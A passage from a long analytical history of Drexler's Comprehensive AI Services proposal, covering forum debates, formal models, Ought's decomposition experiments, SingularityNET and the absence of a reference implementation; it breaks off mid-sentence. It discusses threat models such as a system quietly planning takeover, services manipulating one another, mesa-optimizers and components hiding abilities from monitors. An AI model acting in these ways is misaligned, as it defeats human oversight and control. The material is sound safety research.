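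By the time of the later comment, Shah no longer found this reassuring. He argued that a system could learn to take over the world without trying and failing first. It could make a plan, study what the plan required, and act only when it was confident of success. A person who intended to engineer a pandemic might similarly start by reading genetics textbooks. Shah agreed with Drexler that learning is separate from competence, but wrote that people might not notice what a system was learning or why.

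He also still believed that integrated systems would win, but he now put the claim in terms of resources. For each task there is some level of data, model capacity and computation at which an end-to-end system overtakes a structured one, at least under the conditions it trained for. Below that level, which is higher for harder tasks, the structured system usually does better.

If one number R stands for all three resources, and R*(d) for the level that a task of difficulty d requires, then R*(d) rises with d. In year t, when developers have resources R(t), integrated systems lead on every task for which R*(d) is below R(t), and structured systems lead on the harder ones. As R(t) grows, integrated systems come to lead on tasks where structured systems used to. Meanwhile, people find harder tasks that at first only structured systems can do.

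On this account, composed systems could always lead on the hardest tasks while losing ground to unified agents on easier ones. A single comparison between a composed system and a unified agent would then settle little, because both Drexler and Shah would predict that the composed system would win on the hardest task of the year. To tell their views apart, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on the same task as models grew and see whether the advantage lasted. Shah expected the pattern to hold until AI was a little beyond human level, and did not predict what would happen after that.

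## 2019 to 2022: Attempts to make the model formal and testable

On 28 March 2019, a member of LessWrong asked what bold predictions CAIS makes about the next ten years. Several earlier reviews of Drexler's report on the forum had dealt mostly with its implications for safety strategy, and this member wanted to discuss its empirical claims. A prediction counted as bold if it was fairly likely under CAIS but unlikely under rival views. The main rival views were those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of aligning very capable agents.

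### The search for a bold prediction

The answers were not very bold. One respondent thought that Drexler expected progress to continue along the lines of recent machine learning, while MIRI saw more need for fundamental insights. The respondent guessed that Drexler would give a 15% chance that AI research would move away from deep learning and reinforcement learning within a decade, and that MIRI would say 25%. These numbers would hardly separate the two views. Suppose somebody began with even odds between them, and deep learning then stayed dominant for the whole decade. The probability of Drexler's view would rise only to

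0.85 / (0.85 + 0.75) ≈ 53%.

Another participant struggled to derive any near-term prediction from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, which mostly describe the limit that AI approaches as it becomes extremely capable. CAIS implies, for example, that data will remain important, whereas a superintelligence might need much less of it. But that prediction isn't bold, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky would probably make it too.

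Past results were also hard to use as evidence for or against CAIS. Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without human examples, as strong evidence that a single AI system could improve very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, arguing that doing very well at one task is little evidence of what it takes to be good at many. A commenter thought CAIS was compatible with either view, because automated research could make a whole collection of services improve just as fast, so speed alone would not be evidence against Drexler's model.

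The same commenter did predict that when a breakthrough depended on tricks specific to one field, more general methods would soon overtake it. This confused another participant, who had understood CAIS to predict poor returns from generality. The commenter replied that CAIS expects poor returns from systems that do many tasks, but not from general building blocks. For example, Google Translate had replaced programs that parsed each sentence with a more general neural network, but it still only translated. The commenter added that Drexler probably disagreed about how important generality was. The prediction was a weak test of CAIS if sympathetic readers could not agree on what CAIS predicted.

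The questioner wanted to leave aside theoretical disputes, such as how far high-level tasks decompose, unless somebody could turn them into measurements. The suggested example was whether the most profitable automation services would show large economies of scope. Economists use this term when it costs less to produce two things together than separately:

C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b),

where C(a, b) is the cost of supplying an amount a of one service and b of another. If one system could translate, drive and draft contracts far more cheaply than three separate systems of equal quality, Drexler's case against integration would be weaker. But costs also fall when separate services share a component, which Drexler expects them to do. A fair measurement would have to compare the integrated system with services that already share whatever they usefully can.

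One respondent put numbers on Ngo's forecast that services would arrive well before a single superhuman system. The respondent listed cognitively difficult jobs, including lawyer, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly accessible AI service let a specialist do it just as well in less than a quarter of the time it used to take, or let someone with little training do it in about the time a specialist used to need. The respondent claimed that over 75% of the jobs would become automatable within 75% of the time until a single superhuman system existed, but admitted that the numbers were arbitrary.

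Nobody can check this claim until the superhuman system arrives, so it was no use as a test within ten years. It also concerns only the order of events, and Shah and Ngo were already sympathetic to the idea that services would come first. They disagreed with Drexler about what would perform better afterwards.

Some expert forecasts about the order already existed. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) reported a survey of 164 people whom they had met at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Respondents estimated when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and when a single broadly capable system could do 90% or 99% of them. The researchers intended some of these scenarios to resemble CAIS and others to resemble AGI. In the combined forecasts, the collection of systems had an even chance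 of reaching 90% in about 25 years and the single system in about 33. For 99% of tasks, the figures were 50 and 56 years.

Respondents were almost bound to expect AI systems collectively to reach 90% of tasks before a single system did, because a single system that could do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the collective question. The size of the gap between the two forecasts is more informative. For 99% of tasks, which is closest to what Drexler means by "comprehensive", the median answer to both questions was 50 years.

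### A diagram of services

In June 2019, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tried to put CAIS into mathematical notation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) presents the main proposals for safe AGI in a common form so that readers can compare their assumptions.

A causal influence diagram shows variables joined by arrows. A square stands for a decision, and a diamond stands for a utility, the quantity that a decision maker tries to increase. The remaining nodes stand for other facts about the world. A solid arrow means one variable causally influences another. A dotted arrow into a square means the decision maker knows that variable when it chooses, and its choice can depend only on variables with such arrows.

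These arrows can reveal an unwanted incentive. Suppose a system predicts share prices and earns a reward when its predictions come true. If traders act on its answers, a path runs from the answer through the price to the reward. The system could then earn its reward by predicting that a company will soon be worthless, since investors who trust the prediction may ruin the company. If nobody reads the answer before the price is known, the answer can't affect the price, so the incentive disappears.

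In the diagram of CAIS, every service has its own decisions and utilities, drawn in its own colour, and the output of one service can be an input to another. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one service that supplies a model of the world, a second that plans and a third that makes decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal. In symbols, service i knows the information Iᵢ and chooses the output dᵢ that maximizes

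E[Uᵢ | Iᵢ, dᵢ],

and the output d₁ of one service may form part of the information I₂ of the next.

An engineer could look for the same kind of unwanted path here, running from the planner's output through the decision service's choice to the planner's own utility. If that path exists, the planner may gain by manipulating the decision service. Drexler's rule for scoring advice removes such a path because the adviser's score does not depend on whether the client accepts the advice.

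Causal influence diagrams suit the individual services better than the whole system. They assume that one or more intelligent systems make choices to maximize some numerical quantity. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption as useful for predicting the behaviour of increasingly powerful systems, whether or not a system physically contains anything that corresponds to its utility. They write that one can view CAIS as a collection of agents, but that the overall system does not fit naturally into an agent-centred view. Their diagram has utilities U₁ and U₂ for individual services, but none for the collection.

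This limitation is serious because Drexler's main claims are about the collection of services. His account of general intelligence depends on services that create other services, which the simple diagram leaves out. A diagram that starts with a fixed goal for each service also offers no obvious way to detect new aims that emerge when the services interact. Everitt and colleagues chose to model frameworks rather than implementations, so they did not specify how to train the services or choose among them.

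### Kovarik's research programme

Ngo had found CAIS more valuable as a research agenda than as a prediction. Vojta Kovarik and five collaborators tried to use it as an agenda during a research programme in 2019 and 2020. According to Kovarik's *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (2020), they planned to look over the technical problems in CAIS and study one in detail, but soon found that they were unsure how to define the basic concepts, how to model the problems, and even what the problems were. Kovarik collected the group's ideas in an introductory document and announced it on LessWrong in April 2020.

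The document covers more than Drexler's model. It includes collections of services that aren't comprehensive, since these could still transform society. It also includes services people provide, because one can view companies and institutions as clusters of services, and advanced AI services will probably be entangled with them.

Kovarik defines a task as an initial state and one or more acceptable end states, with the context supplying some description of the world. A system accomplishes the task by moving the world from the initial state to one of the end states. Services accomplish tasks, and a system of services is a set of interdependent services. In the document's simple abstract model, each service takes inputs, produces outputs and has a loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The model is close to the DeepMind diagram, but it has a loss in place of each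 utility and allows people among the services. Shah commented on a part of the model that gave utilities to the humans, noting that the document did not go on to use it.

His main objection was that the definition of a task was too broad. "Become supreme ruler of the world" qualifies because it has an initial state and an end state, yet it is the kind of goal people associate with a dangerous agent. Twitching at random also qualifies, so a machine that twitches would count as a service. The definition Shah had used in his own summary required bounds on results, resources and time, but s₀ and G include none of these.

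Kovarik accepted the twitching machine as a valid service that nobody would want to build or pay for. On the larger point, he suggested that the fault might lie in the definition of a service. For example, a system could build him a house he would like by asking routine questions, choosing a standard design and following a fixed procedure, calling on other services as needed, or it could do the same task in a very agent-like way. Shah had no strong opinion on which definition was at fault, but he thought that together they missed the essential difference between a service and an agent.

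Kovarik's example makes the problem harder. If a service and an agent can both accomplish the same task, nobody can tell them apart from a description of the task. The difference must be in how the system works, such as which actions it considers, what it may use and when it stops. Anyone building a reference implementation of CAIS would need to specify these things, and neither definition did.

Shah also objected to the document's research questions, which included unemployment, system maintenance, blackmail, correlated failures and side-channel attacks, in which information leaks by an unintended route. He thought most of them were part of a bigger question, how to design a good society that can handle new technology. He considered them worth studying, but would have looked for economists and political theorists to study them.

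Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that this was the main point of CAIS. He argued that human society did not work well by default, so people had to develop laws, norms, contracts and standards to improve it. A society of AI systems would not work by default either, he said, and only AI researchers could find out how to make such systems interact as people do under those institutions. Kovarik suspected that Dennis was thinking of the parts of society that consist almost entirely of AI systems, and Shah of the human parts that must adjust to them. Kovarik also pointed out that some of the problems were technical, such as stopping errors from spreading between services or preventing unwanted agency from appearing. Shah accepted this point and changed the summary in his newsletter.

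Shah wrote in that summary that there had "not been much followup research" in the fifteen months since Drexler's report. As Shah understood it, Kovarik's explanation was that the report's concepts of task and service were hard to formalize, and Kovarik agreed with the points in the summary. Kovarik proposed that researchers list the report's hypotheses and formalize some of them, perhaps beginning with the claim that nobody would have a compelling reason to replace narrow services with an agent. He also asked how narrow and general algorithms differ in effectiveness, and whether economic pressure would favour general ones. A comparison of working systems would address these questions, but Kovarik did not propose building such systems in his post.

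### How other papers used the report

Drexler's idea entered the research literature before his report did. Under "Alternate Views", *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) spends a paragraph on his argument about automated AI research, citing a private communication from 2017. The next paragraph cites Bostrom and Gwern on the pressure to turn tools into agents, and adds that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every part is specialized. These two paragraphs already outline much of the later dispute. Citations of the report itself continued into 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* included it in its references.

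A few papers developed the idea of Comprehensive AI Services further. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave it only one paragraph in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), but they based that paragraph on a model of why narrow tasks might be safer. They were concerned about "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that search for actions that serve some objective. That objective may differ from the one developers used in training.

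Suppose a system must handle N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training applies a total optimization effort P. Part of this effort, f(x), goes into producing a system that can do an amount x of its own optimization in each situation. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the system can apply the whole of x to whichever situation it is in. The total optimization for each situation is therefore

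(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If f(x) rises faster as x increases, and P is large enough, this total is greatest where f′(x) = N. As N grows, the best x grows too, so training in a more varied environment favours systems that do more searching of their own. Developers could keep N small by building many narrow services instead of one general system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this might make mesa-optimizers less likely and still be competitive.

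They call it a toy model with questionable assumptions, and offer no experiment to support it. The model is also less reassuring about some services than others. A translator of weather reports has a small N, but an orchestrator must handle any request, so its N may be nearly as large as a unified agent's. On this model, the pressure towards internal search would be strongest in the orchestrator, the component that Ngo had worried about most.

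The philosopher Joe Carlsmith engaged more directly with Drexler in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defining the systems that concerned him partly in response to contrasts in Drexler's report. These systems have advanced capabilities, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over it. They need not have long-term goals, learn while in use or modify themselves, and they may consist of many interacting parts that do not plan this way individually. Carlsmith observed that Drexler's arguments against the usefulness of agents often concerned self-improving or unbounded agents, which were not the kind Carlsmith had in mind.

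His example is a system that takes over a chief executive's long-term planning. One component predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, which we can write as V(p) for a plan p. Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, with A(p) = 1 if they would. A third generates plans that the first component predicts will do well, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into subtasks for other systems. Together they look for

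p* = argmax V(p), subject to A(p) = 1.

No component needs to be trying to achieve this, but the combined system is designed to plan towards it as a strategically aware agent would. The components resemble those Drexler recommended, including his predictive model of human approval. Carlsmith's conclusion is thus much the same as that of Dai's exchange with Shah about a planner and an executor. If Carlsmith is right, building a system out of services does not prevent it from being an agent.

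On this account, services can still give people a place to intervene. Carlsmith noted that a person could perform some of the subtasks, including oversight, and that this might be a useful check. He also expected pressure to remove people as the rest of the system became faster. He remained cautious about how much planning most tasks would require, because claims that AI must do a task the way people do it had a poor record. He would find it a substantial comfort if strategic planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

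### Follow-up on LessWrong

LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* topic page gives a rough idea of how much discussion continued outside formal papers. By early 2025 it listed 23 posts. Seven were from 2019, all before September, and they drew 146 comments, more than half of them on Shah's summary. Three were from 2020, none from 2021 and three from 2022, and these six drew fewer than 50 comments in total. Members tag posts by hand, so the page will have missed some, but the discussion had clearly faded well before it revived in 2023. The posts from 2020 to 2022 were mostly conceptual, although one linked to research that gave language models access to physics simulators.

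One of the 2020 posts, Jan Kulveit's *Box inversion hypothesis*, came out of a retreat in late 2018. Researchers from several organizations, including the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, looked there for the sources of their disagreements, with Drexler and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant at the centre. Kulveit, who also collaborated with Kovarik, proposed that many technical problems of CAIS correspond to problems in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents that MIRI pursued, closely enough that some solutions on one side carry over to the other.

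The name comes from circle inversion, which turns a circle inside out. It moves a point at distance r from the centre of a circle of radius R to distance R²/r in the same direction, so points near the centre land far away, but curves that cross still cross afterwards. In the traditional picture of AI risk, a powerful agent sits in a box and people worry that it will get out. In Kulveit's picture of CAIS, humanity is in the box, and the worry is that a powerful economy of services outside will crush it.

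In one of Kulveit's examples, an unwanted optimizer that forms inside an AI system corresponds to a "moloch", a group of services that together behave like an agent with bad objectives. In another, an AI system that manipulates its operator corresponds to an addictive service. A commenter asked whether he meant a real mathematical mapping, and if so, what corresponded to the centre of the circle, which has no image under inversion. Kulveit had already called his text inadequate after two years of trying to improve it, and said he was publishing it in the hope that someone else would explain the ideas better.

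In June 2022 he took up part of the work himself, launching the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague with Tomáš Gavenčiak. One of its first three projects, on ecosystems of AI services, drew on parts of CAIS. For this project, the group assumed a world in which no single agent has enough power to take over, and asked when a moloch might emerge. One commenter replied that the relationship between developers and a single AI system was vastly more difficult and more lethal than any of the other relationships the group wanted to study. Researchers who held that view had little reason to work on CAIS.

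Kulveit tried again in *Box inversion revisited* (2023), with fuller examples. One is about the service catalogue, which matches what people want to the services that can provide it. CAIS depends on this catalogue for part of its safety, because the authorities can arrest anyone who orders a service to destroy the world. But a company might offer designs for ferrofluidic vacuum rotary feedthroughs, which are seals that let a turning shaft pass into a vacuum chamber, and it is less clear whether a government that wants to stop a hostile state from developing AGI should keep track of those. An agent's concepts can fail to match the world in a similar way.

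Another example concerns the security services that would protect people in a world of powerful AI services. Other services might overpower them, or they might turn into a dictatorship or into something no human could understand. Kulveit compared preventing this to building an agent that continues to accept correction as it becomes more capable. These comparisons can help a researcher notice a neglected problem. Researchers could in principle test his second proposition by applying a solution from one side to the other, but his examples only match problems with problems. Five years after the retreat, he wrote that he still had no satisfying formalization.

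## Why no group built a reference system

By 2020 formal work on CAIS had run into trouble over basic definitions, but engineers often build things that nobody has defined properly. A reference implementation is a working system that follows a stated design and that others can inspect, run and compare with alternatives. It could have advanced the argument between Drexler and his critics without waiting for a theory. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built a system to the CAIS design and compared its performance and safety with those of a unified agent.

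A system counts as a reference system here only if its builders followed Drexler's design and measured unsafe behaviour. Companies have made many products out of several AI components, and researchers have compared composed systems with single agents, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but none of this work met both conditions.

The search for exceptions was limited. It did not systematically cover the literature of 2025 and 2026, and it would have missed private systems and any whose builders never mentioned CAIS. LessWrong's topic page on AI services, a likely place for an announcement, has posts up to July 2024. The closest titles are about a "CAIS-inspired approach" to more interpretable AI, from March 2023, and about AI systems written in plain code, from April 2024. No post announces a finished system in its title, though a post may contain more than its title suggests. A search of research preprints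 for an implementation led first to the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, which isn't a working system. The abbreviation also produces false matches. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses "CAIS" for compound AI systems, which join language models to components such as search tools.

### What the system would need

Drexler never wrote a specification that an engineer could build from, so one has to assemble it from different parts of his report.

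The system would start with a set of bounded services, each with its own developers or at least its own training and tests. The designers would specify what each service accepts, what it returns, how much time and computation it may use, and which other services it may call. The limits and permissions matter because, as Kovarik and Shah found, a service can't be distinguished from an agent by a description of its task. Drexler suggests several controls that don't require anyone to understand a network's internals. Developers can restrict the information a service learns from, compress the service into a smaller model that holds less information, or restart it from a saved copy after each job so that it keeps no memory of that job.

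Next is a way to match tasks to services, which Drexler had proposed doing by representing both as vectors and looking for near neighbours. He also describes linking each service to every task it has attempted, with a score for how well it did. If training has arranged the vectors well, the distance between a task and a service should predict that score. An experimenter could test this by hiding some of the scores, training the vectors on the rest, and checking whether short distances predict good results for the hidden pairs. If they did, the system would be choosing services by their suitability; otherwise it would need another method, which Drexler allows for.

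The system also needs a service that creates new services when no existing one fits. Doing so is slow and costly the first time, so it is worthwhile only if the new service gets enough use. Suppose it costs F to develop and c each time it runs, while a general agent costs a larger amount g for the same job. The new service is cheaper overall once the number of uses n satisfies

n > F / (g − c).

If F is $1,000, g is $3 and c is $1, the service pays for itself after 500 uses. A job that comes up only twice should go to the agent, or to an existing service that does it less well.

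The system would also have to log what passes through the channels between services in a form that outsiders can examine, which is harder if services exchange vectors that people can't read. Drexler suggests training a separate network to extract a particular kind of information from such a vector. If the network can recover an image, for instance, the vector must contain image information. If it can't, the information is probably absent, unless some component is deliberately hiding it.

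He also makes a stronger claim about channels, that under the right training pressure, a component that can call an efficient outside service for some ability will not develop that ability itself. It will then have to call the service whenever it needs the ability, and a monitor can see those calls. If he is right, designers can decide where in the system an ability is located, but otherwise a component may have abilities that never show up in the logs.

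Finally, the design must specify which actions need human approval before they happen. Drexler asks for little of this in basic AI research, but in biomedical research he calls for strong oversight of resource investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and institutional rules often require it anyway. For strategic decisions, he recommends that AI systems offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and that a person choose among them. He reasons that a system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. A reference system would have to enforce these approvals and record how long people took over them, since that delay is one of its drawbacks.

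### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Both systems would have to attempt the same tasks. Some should divide easily, like Drexler's engineering example, and others should resemble writing Ngo's critique, which required him to keep an overall impression of the subject in mind. The set would also need tasks that neither system's developers had seen, because CAIS's generality lies in its ability to take on new work.

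The two systems should use equally capable models and have access to the same outside software. Otherwise the experiment might only show that one team had a better model. They should also have the same budget of computation, tokens or money. The formula above shows why this is harder than it sounds. If the budget covers only running the systems, it omits the resources used to develop the composed system's specialists. If it also covers all development, a short trial will make those specialists look wasteful. An experimenter could report both totals and the number of uses at which the ranking changes. The unified agent's training should be counted the same way.

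A comparison has to measure both success and safety, since a system that refuses every task never does anything unsafe. For a given budget B, let S(B) be the share of tasks a system completes and U(B) the share of runs in which it goes outside its permissions, deceives its users or causes some other harm named in advance. U is useful to compare when the systems have similar values of S. If the composed system is safer but completes fewer tasks, there is a trade-off, which would cast doubt on Drexler's claim that nothing need be lost.

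Measuring U fairly is difficult because a composed system exposes more of what it does. Investigators reading its logs may find violations that would stay hidden inside a single agent, which would make the more transparent system look worse. They could reduce this bias by counting only effects in the test environment, such as the opening of a forbidden file, rather than internal messages. Measuring rare harms also requires many trials. If a system does nothing unsafe in n independent runs, its true rate of unsafe behavior could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

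It would help to add another version of the composed system, with the same components but shared memory and no restrictions on messages. If that version performed better and behaved worse, the boundaries would have caused both differences. Without it, a gap between the composed system and the agent might have many causes. Since Shah expected integrated systems to overtake structured ones as resources grew, the experiment would also need repeating with larger models.

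### Ought's experiments with people

Before large language models spread, the most informative work on task decomposition used people in place of machines. Ought, a research nonprofit, studied "factored cognition", the idea that difficult thinking can be split into small pieces for workers who each see only part of the problem. Owain Evans, who took part in the research, explained on LessWrong that the experiments involved no machine learning. The aim was to learn whether two methods of supervising AI could work. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to many AI assistants. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. Like CAIS, both methods depend on splitting up a judgment and recombining the parts.

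*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants acted as judges. A judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was, given the evidence shown.

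At least four people judged every step. Ought chose a percentile of their estimates, which we can call J(s) for step s, and a threshold θ. It accepted an argument only if every step passed:

accept if J(s) > θ for all steps s.

An argument was therefore only as strong as its weakest step. The main analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and drew on 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, about four steps per argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so its verdicts were right 69% of the time. A version with quotations but no subclaims was right 65% of the time, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

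These are the most favourable figures, because Ought picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the judgments. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that small changes in the settings altered the results, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form.

The mistakes are more instructive than the totals. In one review the critic complained about "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". From these words a judge could reasonably conclude that the film was about high-school activists, but a reader of the whole review would learn that they were older. Writing S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full text, Ought describes cases in which

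P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The evidence against S could be spread across a 5,000-character review, so that no 200-character quotation would contain enough of it. Similarly, a critic might spend two paragraphs showing that a film was avant-garde without ever saying so. This kind of evidence can be lost when the pieces are small, which is close to Ngo's worry about work that depends on an overall impression. Such work may still be possible to divide. Ought thought that larger arguments, and rebuttals that included explanations as well as quotations, might help.

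Sound arguments are also more likely to be rejected as they get longer. If each sound step passes with probability p, independently of the rest, a sound argument with k steps passes with probability pᵏ. Accepting 10 of 24 true claims, at 4.2 steps each, implies a p of about 0.81, and at that rate a sound twenty-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time. The steps weren't really independent, and Ought traced many of the wrong rejections to mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. Even so, a composed system that requires every component to approve a result needs much more reliable components as its chains get longer.

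Ought's experiment had no equivalent of a unified agent. The experts who read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so Ought assumed that reading everything was better. The longer arguments took about 32 judgments each, so for a matched comparison Ought would have had to give other people the full review and the time needed for 32 judgments, then check their answers in the same way. The experiment did include a rough test of safety, because arguments for false claims are attempts to mislead, and one can count how many succeed. A later commenter on Evans's post asked what had happened to the work and what it implied for schemes of this kind.

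### SingularityNET's marketplace

SingularityNET had real AI services but ran no experiment with them. It began in 2017 as an online marketplace where developers publish AI services and other people or programs pay to use them. Transactions go through a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. According to the vendor listing on SoftwareOne, the platform holds payments in escrow and tracks successful calls to each service. A white paper by NuNet, a partner project, says outside programs can also contract services from the marketplace.

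SingularityNET aimed to be more than a marketplace. One of its early code pages describes many AI agents working as a whole, with the hope of combining them into "a single dynamic intelligence". DIA, a data provider, reports that the network has its own language for agents to communicate in. In principle, one service could hire several others for a job and pay them automatically, with no central planner. That resembles Drexler's picture of services that call on other services. But the goal of a single intelligence is closer to what worried him, since he warned that interacting services might together come to behave like an agent.

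In practice, people did much of the coordinating on SingularityNET. The marketplace made it possible to connect services, but users had to work out which connections were useful. *SingularityNET*, by Built on Cardano, describes a registry that stores each service's organization and descriptive tags, which users search. The full registry was on the Ethereum blockchain, but a central copy handled searches because querying the blockchain was slow and expensive. *SingularityNET*, an entry in AI Agent Store's anonymous directory, explains that users or developers choose the services, put them in order, manage the payments and review the results. Both descriptions are secondary, and the directory is weak evidence by itself, but they agree.

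| Requirement | Ought's experiment | SingularityNET |
|---|---|---|
| Separately developed, bounded services | Bounded jobs, but people did them | Independent AI services, with no known common limits on time or resources |
| Matching tasks to services | Researchers gave out the steps | Users search a registry and choose |
| A service that creates services | None | Human developers add new services |
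| Inspectable channels | Public record of arguments and judgments | Records of calls and payments |
| Human approval points | People made every judgment | Users can review results |
| Comparison with a unified agent | None | None known |
| Measure of unsafe behaviour | Share of false claims accepted | None known |

Ought could explain how its results came about but had no machines. SingularityNET had machines, but no published test measured what they could do together. Neither project set out to implement CAIS, so the gaps in the table are not failures by their own standards. Both lacked an automated service that creates services, which is also what makes Drexler's collection general.

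### Reasons within the proposal

The closest thing to a stated explanation is Kovarik's view, as reported by Shah, that tasks and services were hard to formalize. Other explanations are inferences, though some rest on facts that Drexler or his colleagues stated.

The report deliberately leaves implementation open. Drexler advises readers to "focus on services, not implementations", an idea he borrows from software engineering, where a designer first decides what a component should do and leaves the method to whoever builds it. Many different systems could therefore claim to follow CAIS, and if one performed badly, a supporter could say that its builders had picked the wrong version. We can only infer that this discouraged anyone, but the inference is plausible because Kovarik's group got stuck on what counted as a service. A group could still choose one version and test it. Drexler's engineering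 pipeline and task vectors were specific enough for small projects, and he listed questions about the vectors that researchers could explore by experiment.

The descriptive side of CAIS may have mattered more. Drexler thought AI developers were already building separate services, and his practical advice follows from that. He proposes interim safety guidelines that would record what developers already did well and place little burden on them, and he recommends work on predictive models of human approval. A reader who accepted all this could help write guidelines or watch the industry, but had no obvious reason to build a demonstration. This effect on readers is an inference from Drexler's advice. McCluskey is a counterexample, because he also thought CAIS was close to standard practice and concluded that trying it would take little work.

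A small system also can't easily demonstrate comprehensiveness, because critics can point to tasks it doesn't handle. Some of the advantages Drexler claimed depend on scale as well. He pointed out that N copies of a system that pool their experience gather a given amount in 1/N of the time, and each bears 1/N of the training cost. This benefit is enormous for a million self-driving cars but hardly shows with five copies in a laboratory. No source gives this as a reason for the missing prototype.

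Drexler's argument limits how much this can explain. He writes that simpler systems will come before advanced ones, and that large successes and failures rarely come before smaller ones. If so, a small prototype could show whether the system fills a gap when a task has no matching service, though not that it would fill every gap. Tests of monitors and channels can be even smaller.

### Reasons in the field

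In 2019, laboratories also had little to compare a composed system with. Drexler wrote that current AI systems were specialized and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". A laboratory could have compared a group of narrow systems with one network trained on the same few games, but not with an agent that could write software, search the literature and plan a project. The lack of such an agent probably prevented a comparison. This is an inference, though a strong one for the first few years, and it gradually stops applying once general language models can act as agents. Smaller tests were still possible, such as lemonhope's proposal to connect two networks and see whether they shared anything useful.

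Drexler gave another reason while writing about a different subject, the combination of neural networks with conventional, rule-based software. He observed that such work requires knowledge from separate specialities, and that specialists have good reasons to stay within their own. He also thought good basic research favours simple systems that may surprise people, while engineering combines reliable parts into complicated ones. He therefore expected too little research on combined systems. The same reasoning would apply to a CAIS prototype, which would be a large engineering project without a customer and might give a machine-learning researcher few new ideas about learning.

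The leading laboratories had the engineers and the money, but they invested in general models. Drexler noted in 2019 that expanding the scope of individual systems was a major focus of research. Once one model could translate, write code and answer questions, developers could use it for several components, and training a separate specialist for each job became harder to justify. This explanation is inferred from where the effort went, and it fits the record well. By 2025, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* could describe a field of compound systems built from independently trained models. The survey recommends clean interfaces that let developers swap components, which Drexler would welcome. It also recommends training the components together, which Shah expected to make the boundaries between them less informative.

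The Future of Humanity Institute, which published the report, mainly developed ideas, and building a large software system would have been a departure from its usual work. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, describes how its researchers looked for neglected subjects, showed that progress was possible, and hoped to hand the work to others when it had matured. The institute did have technical AI safety researchers, who published at machine-learning conferences. But the team that grew largest studied AI governance, and it left the university in 2021 to become an independent organization.

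Money wasn't the main obstacle. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, much of this remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had limited capacity to handle hiring and later imposed a freeze. He recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

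The freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising began in 2020, about a year after Drexler's report came out, and the institute gradually lost its lead researchers and many junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its final statement, quoted in Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, mentioned "increasing administrative headwinds". Oxford's account is less detailed. A university statement, quoted in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, calls the closure a difficult decision and credits the institute with an important contribution.

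None of these accounts mentions a plan for a CAIS prototype that the freeze cut short. The institute's troubles can help explain why its researchers didn't return to the subject when language models made experiments cheaper, but not why nobody elsewhere took it up. By Shah's count, almost nobody was working on CAIS in 2019. With so few people interested, a project that no company needed and no research group was responsible for could easily fail to happen without any special obstacle.

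### Whether a forecast needs a prototype

A defender of Drexler could reply that none of this matters, because CAIS is mainly a forecast about how a whole industry will develop. An economist who predicts that companies will outsource more work tests the prediction by watching what companies do rather than by starting one. Drexler's concluding claim, that increasingly general services will come before advanced general agents and form part of the world those agents enter, is a prediction of this kind. A prototype from 2019 would have provided little evidence for or against it.

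Drexler also hedges some of his safety claims. He presents his controls on information and channels as possibilities, and says he isn't claiming that any particular one will be necessary or sufficient. In his view, developers should decide which to use as they gain experience. On this reading, his report can't fail merely because one control turns out to be weak.

The reply works for the forecast but not for the recommendation. Drexler writes that architectures which keep to the services model "can readily avoid" the classic risks of self-modifying agents, and that they can do so without giving up efficiency or generality. Those are claims about how one design compares with another, and the industry's choices can't confirm them. Companies might build services that are less safe than he hoped, or build agents although services would have worked just as well. Several specific claims remain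 open until somebody tests them:

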